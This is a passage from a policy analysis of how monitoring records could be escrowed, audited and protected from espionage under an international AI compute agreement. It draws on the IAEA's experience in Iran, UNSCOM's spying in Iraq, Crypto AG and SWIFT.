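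According to The Iran Primer, when the three months ran out in May, hardline lawmakers demanded that Iran delete the footage, and the speaker of parliament said the IAEA would have no right to it. On 24 May Grossi and Salehi agreed to extend the arrangement for another month. Iran's Supreme National Security Council said Iran would keep the recordings for that month to give diplomacy another chance, according to Iran Watch's *Iranian Envoy Informs IAEA about Tehran's One-Month Extension of Agreement*. Four days later, however, Iran wrote to the IAEA that the understanding had expired, that it had decided not to extend it, and that it had only chosen not to erase the data for up to a month. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether Iran was obliged to keep the data.

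Grossi asked in mid-June what would happen after the 24th. On 25 June the IAEA reported that Iran had not replied. Iranian officials indicated informally that the equipment was still running, but the agency could not confirm this. Equipment that does not send its data to Vienna needs servicing at least every three months, and that period ended in late August. On 12 September Iran and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under both IAEA and Iranian seals.

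By then some data had disappeared. After an incident on 23 June at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts, Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras. When inspectors saw them in September, one was badly damaged and another was destroyed, with its storage medium and recording unit missing. On 26 September Iran refused to let inspectors into the workshop to install replacements, which the IAEA said was contrary to the new agreement. Iran allowed new cameras in December, but the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

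On 8 June 2022 Iran asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to remove all the equipment it had installed under the nuclear deal. Over the next three days inspectors took down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter. The removal did not include about 40 cameras required by Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi warned that it would be "a fatal blow" to the deal if the cameras were not restored within three to four weeks (Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022)). According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings, but only if the gap lasted no longer than that.

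The gap lasted much longer. By September the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had, even if Iran supplied every record and the recordings proved complete and accurate. The removed cameras and their data were stored at the Iranian sites under the agency's seals. They were still there on 10 November 2022, when the IAEA said any new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would remain uncertain. Reviewing the footage would also take a great deal of work. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) estimates that there is about a year and a half of video.

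The seals would have made it hard for Iran to alter the recordings unnoticed, but they didn't let the agency read the recordings. Because Iran held the only copy, it could threaten to erase the evidence, prolong its storage a month at a time, and trade it for something unrelated to its authenticity. An encrypted copy outside Iran, with the key split among several holders, would have removed most of that leverage. It would also have saved whatever the Karaj cameras had transmitted before the incident.

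A second copy could not have covered the months after June 2022, when nothing was recording. Iran might also have refused one, since the likely alternative in February 2021 was to switch the equipment off at once. An AI agreement should therefore create the second copy from the first day of monitoring, before any dispute arises. Its release should depend on a question about compliance, never on sanctions or trade.

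### Silence, refusal and withdrawal

Iran failed to answer in June 2021, refused access that September and ended the extra monitoring in June 2022. An escrow rule should deal separately with silence, refusal of access and an end to monitoring, because each creates a different problem for the monitoring side.

A state can keep its options open by not replying to a challenge. In the summer of 2021, the IAEA wrote letters and relied on informal hints while the servicing deadline approached. If State A does not reply to a challenge in time, the rules should automatically treat this as a refusal, so that nobody has to judge its intentions. The custodian should also suspend all scheduled deletion as soon as State B files the challenge, so that State A cannot stay silent until the records expire.

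State A may have a good reason to refuse. For example, a hall might be unsafe after a fire, or contain military work that State A does not want even a sealed computer to examine. State A should have a short time to offer another way of answering the same question, such as opening the records elsewhere. If it offers nothing adequate, the refusal is a breach, and the key holders may open the second copy without State A's help.

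Withdrawal is harder to handle, because a state that leaves an agreement no longer accepts its deadlines. In 2021 Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reminded Iran that its safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending the rule on early notice of new nuclear facilities. Iran stopped applying the rule anyway. Similar wording in an AI agreement would establish that a state had violated the agreement, but would not make it hand over any records.

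The agreement could require six months' notice of withdrawal, with monitoring and audits continuing until the last day. Records from before the exit could stay in escrow for another two years, available only for challenges about that period. State A would need this limit to prevent State B from searching its archive once the two had become open opponents. In practice, such terms protect only what is outside State A's territory, because State A could seize everything else.

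### What a clean random audit proves

If a fraction *p* of the records would fail a check, *n* random checks all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, State B sets this probability at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

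*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean checks, State B can be 95 per cent confident that violations make up less than about 1 per cent of the records, which is 3 divided by the number of checks. For 99 per cent confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3, and the limit rises to about 1.5 per cent.

These figures mean that if violations made up 1 per cent or more of the records, at most about one audit in 20 would find none. They do not mean that State A has a 95 per cent chance of being honest. If one of the 300 checks fails, the upper limit on the violation rate rises to about 1.6 per cent, and State B has a suspicious record to investigate.

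The rule holds only if the draw covers every record that should exist, including missing ones, and State A has committed to the records before learning which ones it has to produce. The two states can make the draw with jointly generated random numbers, like those the gateway's warden uses. Every check must also detect a violation when there is one. If checks detect only half of violations, State B needs 600 clean checks to reach the 1 per cent limit.

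The choice of what to count as a record matters as much as the number of checks. Suppose the March log has 10,000 entries, one of which hides a forbidden run. A random selection of 300 entries would include it 3 per cent of the time. If State B instead selects chip-minutes at random, it is more likely to check a large job than a small one. A run of 10^24 operations would take up 0.93 per cent of the site's chip-hours in March, so about 320 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the operator spread the run evenly over a year, State B would need about 3,800 checks for the same chance, or roughly ten a day.

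Smaller audits can still deter cheating. Cankaya borrows a model from Aumann and Lindell in which a cheater wants above all to avoid detection, and cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. With 300 checks, violations in 0.1 per cent of records have a 26 per cent chance of being detected. That would deter State A if it stood to lose about four times as much from being caught as it hoped to gain. But State B cannot measure the loss or the gain well, and a government that expected a decisive military advantage might accept the risk.

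Random audits are poor at finding a single small violation. Challenges are much better for that, because an engineer's tip can direct State B to the right hall and week. But a challenge reveals what State B suspects and perhaps who told it, and even 300 clean challenges would not justify the 3/*n* limit, because State B did not choose those records at random. An agreement therefore needs both methods. Audits also make challenges less inflammatory, because the operator will have routinely opened records hundreds of times before State B makes its first accusation.

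### Where to open the records

| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's site | The originals never leave the building | State A can close the room |
| Jointly checked data centre | Neither state controls the building | Sensitive records have to travel, and records from many sites pass through one place |
| Agency headquarters | Analysts can compare the records with satellite images and tips | State A has to trust staff and computers it does not control |

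Cankaya prefers to keep data at the operator's site and does not let confidential data leave it, even when encrypted. This protects State A against anyone who copies the files and later breaks the encryption, but it would leave State B in the same position as the IAEA in Iran. Each additional site also needs its own secure room, which adds another place where secrets could leak.

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data centre that a neutral country or an international institution would run and both states would inspect and monitor. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without both states' consent. State A would send its encrypted originals there, and State B would send its tests, which it might also want to keep secret so that State A could not prepare for them. Computers there would confirm that the originals matched the earlier commitments, run the tests,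 release the result and delete the data in a way both sides could verify.

Each state might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building if it feared an attack. That right would protect secrets, but a state facing an unfavourable verdict could use it to stop the examination. The right is tolerable only if another copy of the records survives elsewhere. Several such centres in different countries would make it harder for one host to extract concessions by threatening to shut its centre down, and would allow a second opinion. According to the proposal, there is no publicly known way to secure such a building against the most capable attackers.

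An agency's headquarters would be the most convenient place for the analysts but the least acceptable to State A. It is probably best to hold routine audits at the operator's site and use a jointly checked centre when State A refuses a challenge. The encrypted second copy outside State A could then contain telemetry and logs, while users' prompts, training data and the models stayed at the site.

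### The sealed audit room

Cankaya's audit room would contain at least three small clusters of computers: one that State A trusts, one that State B trusts and one that a third party trusts. As with the key holders, the clusters' hardware and software would have to differ. The room would have no outside connections apart from a few guarded optical links, and might need only three racks. A check would run like this:

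1. State B sends in the hashes it wants to check over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the original data and the details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each cluster hashes the originals and compares the results with the commitments.
4. Each cluster reruns the computation.
5. Each cluster tests the work against the agreement, for instance by checking whether the model is on an approved list.
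6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short signed verdict leaves the room over a fibre that both states can read.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which State B may not trust if it did not make them. Cankaya would have a small, simple computer control these chips. It would give them the inputs but withhold the output that the operator claims to have produced, then compare that output with the result of the rerun. A rigged chip would therefore not have the output it needs to fake a match.

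Arms-control researchers have built similar systems for nuclear warheads. CIVET, one of those Cankaya cites, analyses radiation measurements on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and gives inspectors only a go or no-go answer. An audit room would have to run far more complicated programs, so its designers could not rely as much on simplicity.

Even a one-word verdict can leak information. State B's cluster could be rigged to disagree, and each disagreement would convey at least one bit. If it could spoil any one of 300 checks or none, there would be 301 possible signals, or about eight bits. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the two sides would investigate. Wiping the clusters after each check would also make it harder to build up a message across checks.

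Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a statement without seeing the data behind it, might eventually replace the room. One system that Cankaya describes took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that rate, 300 checks would take a manageable 67 chip-hours or so. But these proofs work with whole numbers and do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips, and the most capable models are much larger.

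### Settling a disputed verdict

Missing or mismatched originals count against the operator, but other problems are less clear. If a rerun gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the job, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters produce different results, no verdict is released and an investigation begins. Cankaya does not specify how to investigate, but says the investigation must attribute the problem to either error or malice.

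The two states should start by repeating the check, because a stray bit flip is very unlikely to happen twice. If the disagreement persists, they could replace the suspect hardware or send the same records to a second room in another country. The second room would run the same programs, including any software bugs, so engineers from both sides should also test the programs on invented data that they can examine freely.

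Requiring unanimity gives State A a veto, because it could use its cluster to block every unfavourable verdict. After a fixed number of repeats, the agreement could accept the verdict of two clusters out of three. The third party's cluster would then decide the result, so both states would want a say in who supplied it.

Human assessors are the last resort. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests letting them examine selected records in a controlled building and send out one bit for each judgement. They can weigh context that a program misses, but nobody can wipe their memories afterwards. The paper discusses barring them from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years and, in extreme cases, requiring them to live and work in isolation, though it considers isolation unworkable in most situations. Few qualified engineers would accept even the employment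 ban without generous pay.

### Keeping and destroying records

Keeping records longer allows more time for suspicions to arise. As Cankaya points out, it also makes cheating riskier, because a cheat has to fool detection software that does not exist yet. But it also gives thieves and codebreakers more time to steal and decrypt the records. Two years would be reasonable for telemetry and logs. Floor plans that inspectors no longer need could be deleted sooner, while State B could keep the hashes indefinitely because they reveal little.

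If each batch has its own key, the holders can make old records unreadable by deleting every copy of their keys, even if encrypted files survive on a forgotten disk. This does not help if someone has broken the cipher, so the custodian should erase the disks as well. Both states should receive a list of the records due for destruction and have time to object. Deletion should never follow automatically from the end of the agreement or from a missed political deadline, as Iran threatened in 2021.

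The audit room needs wiping much more often. Cankaya describes one method: fill all of a machine's memory with random data, then demand samples of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that had secretly kept other data would not have room for all the random data. Clearing the fast memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and clearing its solid-state drives would take hours.

### A challenge at the example site

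In September an engineer tells State B that part of hall 4 spent several weeks in March training a forbidden model. The workload log lists the work there as inference. State B challenges one hour of telemetry from 64 chips, with these invented results:

| Hours after filing | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | State B names the chips, the hour from 14:00 on 12 March and three log fields: dates, number of chips and type of work. Only the panel receives the engineer's account. The custodian suspends deletion of all March records. |
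| 12 | One panellist objects, which is not enough to stop the challenge. State A has 24 hours to bring the originals to the audit room. |
| 30 | State A refuses, saying that hall 4 was doing military work. |
| 36 | The deadline passes. The agency offers to open the records at a jointly checked data centre instead, with State A's observers present. |
| 60 | State A has not accepted. The agency declares a breach and asks the key holders to open the second copy. |
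| 72 | State B and two custodians use their key shares. With one key per chip per day, they unlock 4.4 gigabytes. The computers keep the 184 megabytes for the relevant hour and delete the rest. |
| 80 | The telemetry matches the hash-tree roots that State B received in March. Two clusters find the power pattern of training, and State A's cluster disagrees. |
| 104 | A second centre repeats the check with the same result. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a signed verdict leaves the building: the log entry is false. |
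| 112 | The clusters at both centres finish wiping their memory while both states' equipment checks them. |

If State A had cooperated, the originals would have reached the audit room by hour 36, and the clusters could have rerun part of the work to identify the model. After the refusal, State B can show other governments that State A broke the access rules and misreported a training job as inference. But it cannot prove that the model was forbidden, because the training code and data never left the site.

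## Whether a neutral custodian reduces the risk of espionage

Supporters of a neutral custodian often argue that it would keep State A's monitoring records away from State B's intelligence services. Governments had a similar dispute over nuclear weapons in 1946, when the United States wanted a working inspection system before it gave up its bombs and the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* describes the Soviet view that inspecting armed forces nobody had agreed to reduce amounted to espionage. In the 1980s a Soviet military journal still dismissed NATO proposals for greater openness as "legitimized espionage" that would help the West aim its missiles.

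The objection had some merit. President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 would have let each side's aircraft survey the other's territory. American leaders did fear a surprise attack, and the flights would have eased that fear. But the United States also had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and lacked accurate information about where to aim them. The flights would have supplied that information too.

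Americans felt similarly about foreign visitors. When a senator doubted that the country would want communists running around its defence plants, William Colby, a former head of the CIA, replied that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not want Soviet colonels in its secret workshops.

Some of these objections were tactical. The chief American negotiator in the arms talks of the early 1970s recalled that President Nixon told his team to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. A neutral custodian might reassure a government that sincerely fears spying, but not one that wants an excuse not to sign.

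Even if a neutral body held the records, State B could learn their contents through six channels:

- Authorised sharing: the rules entitle State B to a copy, or the custodian gives it one in return for help.
- Seconded staff: employees on loan from a government continue to report to it.
- Tampered equipment: a supplier hides an extra function in a sensor, computer or encryption device.
- Legal compulsion: a court or ministry orders the custodian to hand over whatever it stores in that country.
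- Intrusion: hackers or burglars steal the records.
- Inference: analysts work out secrets from the custodian's published findings.

### Eavesdropping through the UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM answered to the Council but depended on a few governments for almost everything. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by its successor, UNMOVIC, governments lent and paid nearly all the commission's headquarters staff and inspectors. UNSCOM began without an approved budget. Governments also provided helicopters, vehicles and an American U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours.

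UNSCOM eavesdropped on the security services that guarded Iraq's weapons to learn how Iraq was hiding them. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that in 1998 a newer device sent intercepted messages by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which relayed some of them to UNSCOM.

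In January 1999, the American government confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the monitoring continued intermittently for nearly three years. The United States gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy the material that concerned disarmament and kept other material for itself.

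UNSCOM had asked for the help, so the sharing was authorised. But in the 1998 arrangement, UNSCOM never had custody of the full data, because the United States received everything first and decided what the inspectors would see. American officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, since the same units protected both the illicit weapons and Saddam Hussein's regime. State B could make a similar excuse about chips, because the telemetry that might reveal a forbidden training run also describes a company's lawful work.

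A second operation remains an allegation. In March 1999 The Washington Post, citing unnamed American officials, reported that US technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The antennas supposedly intercepted microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out that, unlike in the confirmed operation, UNSCOM did not know about the spying and the information had nothing to do with banned weapons. The UN secretary-general and both of UNSCOM's chairmen denied knowing about it.

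The White House neither confirmed nor denied that UNSCOM had been kept uninformed. A spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said that everything it did was meant to support UNSCOM (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). Press accounts also differed. Vest and Madsen (1999) note that The New York Times described a single CIA spy setting up an automatic listening device, while Time described several military intelligence officers planting bugs. Vest and Madsen also accuse other countries, notably France and Russia, of using inspectors as spies.

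Seconded staff were a problem too. Hans Blix, who had headed the IAEA and later led UNSCOM's successor, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that some members of UNSCOM's teams came from intelligence services and performed "a sort of dual function", though he did not know how often. Teams flew into Iraq through an American base in Bahrain and attended debriefings there afterwards. An inspector can tell officials from home a great deal just by describing a visit, without stealing any documents.

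### The rules for UNMOVIC

The revelations discredited UNSCOM. In March 1999 a panel of experts gave the UN Security Council recommendations on staff and intelligence, and in December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The resolution creating UNMOVIC made its staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government.

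| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employer of most staff | Their own governments | The UN, on fixed-term contracts |
| Transit base | American base in Bahrain | Cyprus |
| Equipment | Mostly from member states | Mostly its own |
| Satellite images | Almost all from member states | Its own commercial purchases, plus some from member states |
| Intelligence agencies | Exchanged information in both directions | Supplied information but had no right to any in return |

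These rules made it harder for a government to place an agent on an inspection team or rig the equipment, but they did not remove either danger. About a third of the experienced staff stayed on from UNSCOM. An employee on a UN contract can still secretly work for someone else, and a government can recruit an employee after the UN has hired them.

UNMOVIC also found that suitable experts were scarce, because few people had ever produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and those who had came from very few countries. An AI agency that was short of chip specialists would likewise have to accept less capable inspectors if it excluded American and Chinese nationals.

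A member state helped to provide the encryption for the inspectors' communications, and UNMOVIC acknowledges that some countries could probably have broken it at considerable cost. The inspectors accepted this because their priority was to keep Iraq from listening. An AI custodian could not accept the same risk, because it would have to keep its records secret from the countries with the best codebreakers.

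Ordinary disorder also caused losses. Neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC fully catalogued its papers, photographs, computer files and samples, and some documents were lost or stolen. When UNSCOM evacuated Baghdad in October 1998, staff destroyed computer hard drives because many could not be removed. A custodian cannot tell whether something is missing unless it knows exactly what it holds, so it should register every file and copy from the first day.

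The rule on intelligence was that the inspectors welcomed information from governments but, as Blix put it, "the traffic is one way". In practice, he thought they probably did tell governments whether a tip had turned out to be right. The panel's recommendations also allowed some dialogue to clarify information.

The Institute for Science and International Security thought it shortsighted to strictly ban inspectors from sharing information with governments. If inspectors never report back, a government cannot learn that one of its informants is unreliable, and it may keep sending inspectors to the wrong places. Governments can also use inspectors' findings to prosecute companies that broke export laws. The institute wanted controlled exchanges about matters within the inspectors' mandate, and it distinguished these from using inspectors to gather intelligence for other purposes.

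At the example site, even short replies could reveal a lot. Suppose State B submits 20 tips a year and learns only whether each one was correct. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. State B could phrase its tips to find out which hall handles military work or which company is testing a new model. The agency should answer only questions about compliance and limit how many it answers, as with challenges.

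There is no public evidence of a comparable spying operation through UNMOVIC. That is mildly encouraging, but its inspections ran only from late November 2002 to 18 March 2003, and a successful operation might have stayed secret.

### Crypto AG and the value of a neutral address

Crypto AG, a Swiss company near Zug, sold encryption machines to governments. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, met the American codebreaker William Friedman in Washington in 1951. Their meeting reportedly laid the basis for an informal understanding that gave the United States control over the company's machines, according to the National Security Archive (2020). In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement in Munich to run the operation together (DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020)).

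*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on a classified CIA history of what followed. The CIA and its partners oversaw Crypto's hiring, weakened its machines' encryption and directed its sales. More than 120 countries bought its equipment, including India, Pakistan, Iran and the Vatican. At times, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the National Security Agency decoded came from Crypto's machines. The BND withdrew in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018.

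The evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the hidden antennas in Iraq. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic. A Swiss parliamentary committee that supervises the intelligence services also obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was genuine.

*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report by the committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, shows that the Swiss foreign intelligence service learned from autumn 1993 onwards that foreign agencies owned the company and that it was exporting weak machines. The Swiss service set out to break the same machines, and later did so with American consent. It kept the operation from successive defence ministers. The committee nevertheless concluded that Swiss law allowed the service to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign agency to gather information about other countries.

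The Crypto AG case is more relevant to the choice of a host country than to custody itself, because the company sold equipment and did not store its customers' records. The committee warned that Switzerland's neutral image can attract foreign intelligence services looking for cover. If an AI custodian were based in a neutral country, that country's intelligence service might cooperate with State B without telling its government. An agreement could require the host to forbid such cooperation by law, though outsiders would struggle to check whether the host complied.

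Inspecting the equipment gives better protection than trusting its country of origin. The committee believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could examine the devices and even influence their design. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's ties to the West and never bought from it, but American spies still learned a good deal about both by reading other countries' communications with them. Similarly, State A could protect its own records perfectly and still lose secrets through a custodian's records about State C, where some of State A's companies rent data centres.

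### When a government orders the custodian to hand over data

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, used to keep copies of its messages in the Netherlands and the United States in case it lost one centre. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to supply large amounts of data from the American centre so that it could trace terrorist finance. SWIFT negotiated limits on the searches, but it could not simply refuse. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, and European data protection authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken European privacy law.

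SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland, and from 2010 it stored messages sent within Europe only in Europe. The United States therefore needed an agreement with the European Union to keep its access. The European Parliament rejected the first version in February 2010 and approved a revised one in July. Under the revised agreement, Europol, the EU's police agency, has to confirm that each American request is as narrow as possible. In 2011 the body supervising Europol's data handling found that the requests were too general to check properly.

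Moving the data gave Europe a say in the transfers but did not end them, and it could not prevent secret access. In 2013, press reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, alleged that the National Security Agency was also spying on SWIFT's network. The European Commission asked the United States for an explanation and said it had found no evidence that Washington had breached the agreement.

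SWIFT became subject to American orders for its data because it kept a backup in the United States to guard against data loss. A custodian of AI monitoring data would also need backups, and each one in another country would expose the records to that country's courts and police. If State B hosted a backup, it could legally obtain the records even if the custodian had its headquarters in a neutral country.

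Legal immunity is the main remedy. Under a 1946 convention, the UN's archives are "inviolable wherever located", so the authorities of member states may not search or seize them. The IAEA has a similar agreement with many of its members. SWIFT, a private company, had no such protection. An AI agency would need immunity in every country where it stored records, including those where it rented space from a private data centre. Its contracts should require the data centre to inform the agency of any government demand for the records and to refuse to comply with it.

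A "data embassy" applies a similar idea to a state's own servers. Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep backups of important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre. Estonia wanted its government to keep functioning if an attack or invasion disabled the computers at home. Luxembourg treats the space much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission.

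State A might therefore offer to keep the second copy of its monitoring records in its own data embassy. That would protect them from the host country, but State A could still erase them or refuse to open them, which would defeat the purpose of having a second copy. It would be better for the international agency to hold the immunity and control the building, while State A's encryption protects the contents.

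Legal immunity does little to protect data from theft. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation in Geneva, has legal immunities in Switzerland, but hackers entered its computers in November 2021 and it did not notice them until January 2022. They had access to data on more than 515,000 people, many of them separated from their families by war, migration or disaster. Immunity can also slow the response to a theft, because the local police need the organisation's permission to examine its computers.

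### Break-ins and alleged leaks at inspectorates

In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Their hired car, parked at the hotel next door, contained an antenna and other equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. The OPCW was then working on two cases of great interest to Russia, the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain and a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Netherlands expelled the men and, in October, published photographs of the equipment. Russia denied that it had tried to hack the OPCW.

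The Dutch government said it had stopped the operation in time, so the case is evidence of attempted espionage but not of lost data. The OPCW relied on Dutch counter-intelligence because it has no service of its own that can follow foreign officers around a city. A custodian in a small neutral country with weak intelligence services might be safer from legal pressure but easier to steal from.

The IAEA has had several intrusions and scares. In 2011 it looked into reports that Iranian officials might have tampered with inspectors' unattended phones and laptops. In 2012 hackers stole the contact details of some of its outside experts from an old server and published them. The agency said it did not believe the hackers had reached confidential safeguards data.

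In a more serious case, the IAEA told its Board in 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this had happened some years earlier. Iran was itself being monitored, and could have used the documents to learn what the inspectors knew and prepare its answers. State A would have the same motive to break into an AI custodian, so the custodian would have to protect State B's tips from State A as carefully as it protects State A's records from State B.

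Spies also target the people who run international bodies. In 2004 The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that the American government had intercepted dozens of phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, and Iranian diplomats.

Iran accuses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of helping spies. In June 2025, Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents and claimed that the agency had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. The IAEA rejected the accusation. No independent party has confirmed that the documents are genuine or that they prove such a leak.

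Israel could have learned some scientists' names without the agency's help. In March 2007 the Security Council publicly listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi in a sanctions resolution. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and Abbasi survived a bombing in 2010 before dying in an Israeli attack in June 2025. The public list does not disprove Iran's claim about other people, but it shows how hard it is to trace a secret to one source. A custodian that recorded who opened each file could rule out some suspects, but this would convince only people who trusted its records.

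### What published findings can reveal

Even a custodian with perfect security has to report its findings to someone. For years the IAEA sent its Board regular reports on the size of Iran's uranium stock at each enrichment level and the centrifuges installed at Iran's declared plants. Journalists usually obtained these reports within hours. Governments needed the figures to judge Iran's nuclear programme, but anyone planning an attack on those plants could also read them.

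The agency's monthly totals of chips used for AI training can reveal more than it intends. Suppose it publishes a combined total for State A's three largest sites, which falls from 90,000 chips in March to 58,000 in April. State B's satellites show that one of the sites was shut down throughout April. If chip use at the other two did not change, State B can infer that the closed site had been using about 32,000 chips for training.

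Encryption does not prevent this, because the agency published the totals deliberately. It could instead publish only whether each state was within its limits and the percentage of chip-hours accounted for in the logs. Before each release, a small team should try to work out secrets from the new figures, all earlier ones and satellite observations. State A could reasonably ask to take part, provided it could object only to unnecessary detail, not to unwelcome findings.

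### One custodian with many secrets

A neutral custodian benefits State A because State B loses any right to State A's records. State B's intelligence services would have to break the agreement to get them, and would risk exposure. The same rules protect State B's records from State A, so both states have a reason to keep the shared archive secure. A state that held only the other's data would not have that reason.

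Equal rules make the findings harder to dismiss as political, but Blix recalled complaints that under such rules the IAEA spent more time inspecting Canada than Libya. He compared its inspectors to airport security staff, who search everyone the same way, but conceded that inspectors also needed to use common sense about where to look.

The main disadvantage of a neutral custodian is that one break-in could expose every member's secrets. If the United States and China each kept their own records, a third country's spies would have to break into two well-defended national systems to read both. A single custodian would be one target with a smaller security budget. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification could centralise information and power unless its designers restrain it.

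Strong states may also refuse to rely on the custodian. If they insist on receiving everything, as the MIRI draft allows for the United States and China, neutral custody protects their records only from weaker members. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence work among their six layers of verification, so they expect states to keep watching each other by their own means. A neutral custodian would reduce what State B receives under the agreement without reducing its reasons to spy on State A directly.

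Suppose that seconded staff, tampered equipment, legal compulsion and intrusion each have an independent 4 per cent chance per year of giving State B a copy of the archive. The 4 per cent figure is invented. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is then 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15 per cent, in a given year, and about 80 per cent over ten years. That is still better for State A than a direct exchange, in which State B is certain to receive the records, but it is poor protection for secrets that matter for a decade.

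The answer changes if the custodian cannot read what it stores:

| What the custodian holds | What a thief gains | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Readable records | The secrets themselves | Nothing |
| Encrypted records and no key | Files that are unreadable for now | Enough key shares, or a way to break the cipher |
| One key share and no records | One share | More shares, and the encrypted records |
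| Hashes only | Proof that records existed | The original records |

In the second row, State B has an 80 per cent chance of stealing the archive within ten years, which would be enough if the records were readable. If they are encrypted, State B also needs the key shares. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, it has about a 25 per cent chance of gaining enough of them in the same period if the custodians renew them annually. If the two events are independent, State B has about a 20 per cent chance of achieving both. The order does not matter much, because State B can keep the encrypted files until it obtains the shares.

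Sealing the records also makes the choice of custodian less important. A court order or a disloyal archivist would yield only encrypted files, so the agency could hire people from many countries and keep backups in several of them. Even a custodian that secretly favoured State B could not read the records without help from other key holders. It could still destroy its copy or refuse to deliver it, which is a reason to have more than one custodian.

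Encryption would leave some channels for espionage open. A rigged sensor could leak readings before encrypting them, as the antennas in Iraq allegedly intercepted messages that UNSCOM never handled. Auditors have to decrypt records to test them, so the audit room's computers would become the most attractive target. Spies could also draw inferences from published findings as easily as before. Encryption would therefore protect the archive well, but State A would have to protect the sensors and the audit room separately.

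### Lower risk and lower fear

State A can badly misjudge the chance that spies will obtain its records. Crypto AG's customers felt safe for decades while the CIA read their messages. The Soviet Union and China were suspicious and avoided the company's machines. A state decides whether to join an agreement based on the risk it perceives, but the damage it suffers later depends on the actual risk.

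UNMOVIC drew a similar distinction when it concluded that an inspection agency must both be independent and appear independent. Fixed-term UN contracts, a transit base in Cyprus and staff from many countries served both purposes. UNMOVIC judged that the range of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. It was assessing its own work, but its view was based on experience with a hostile government.

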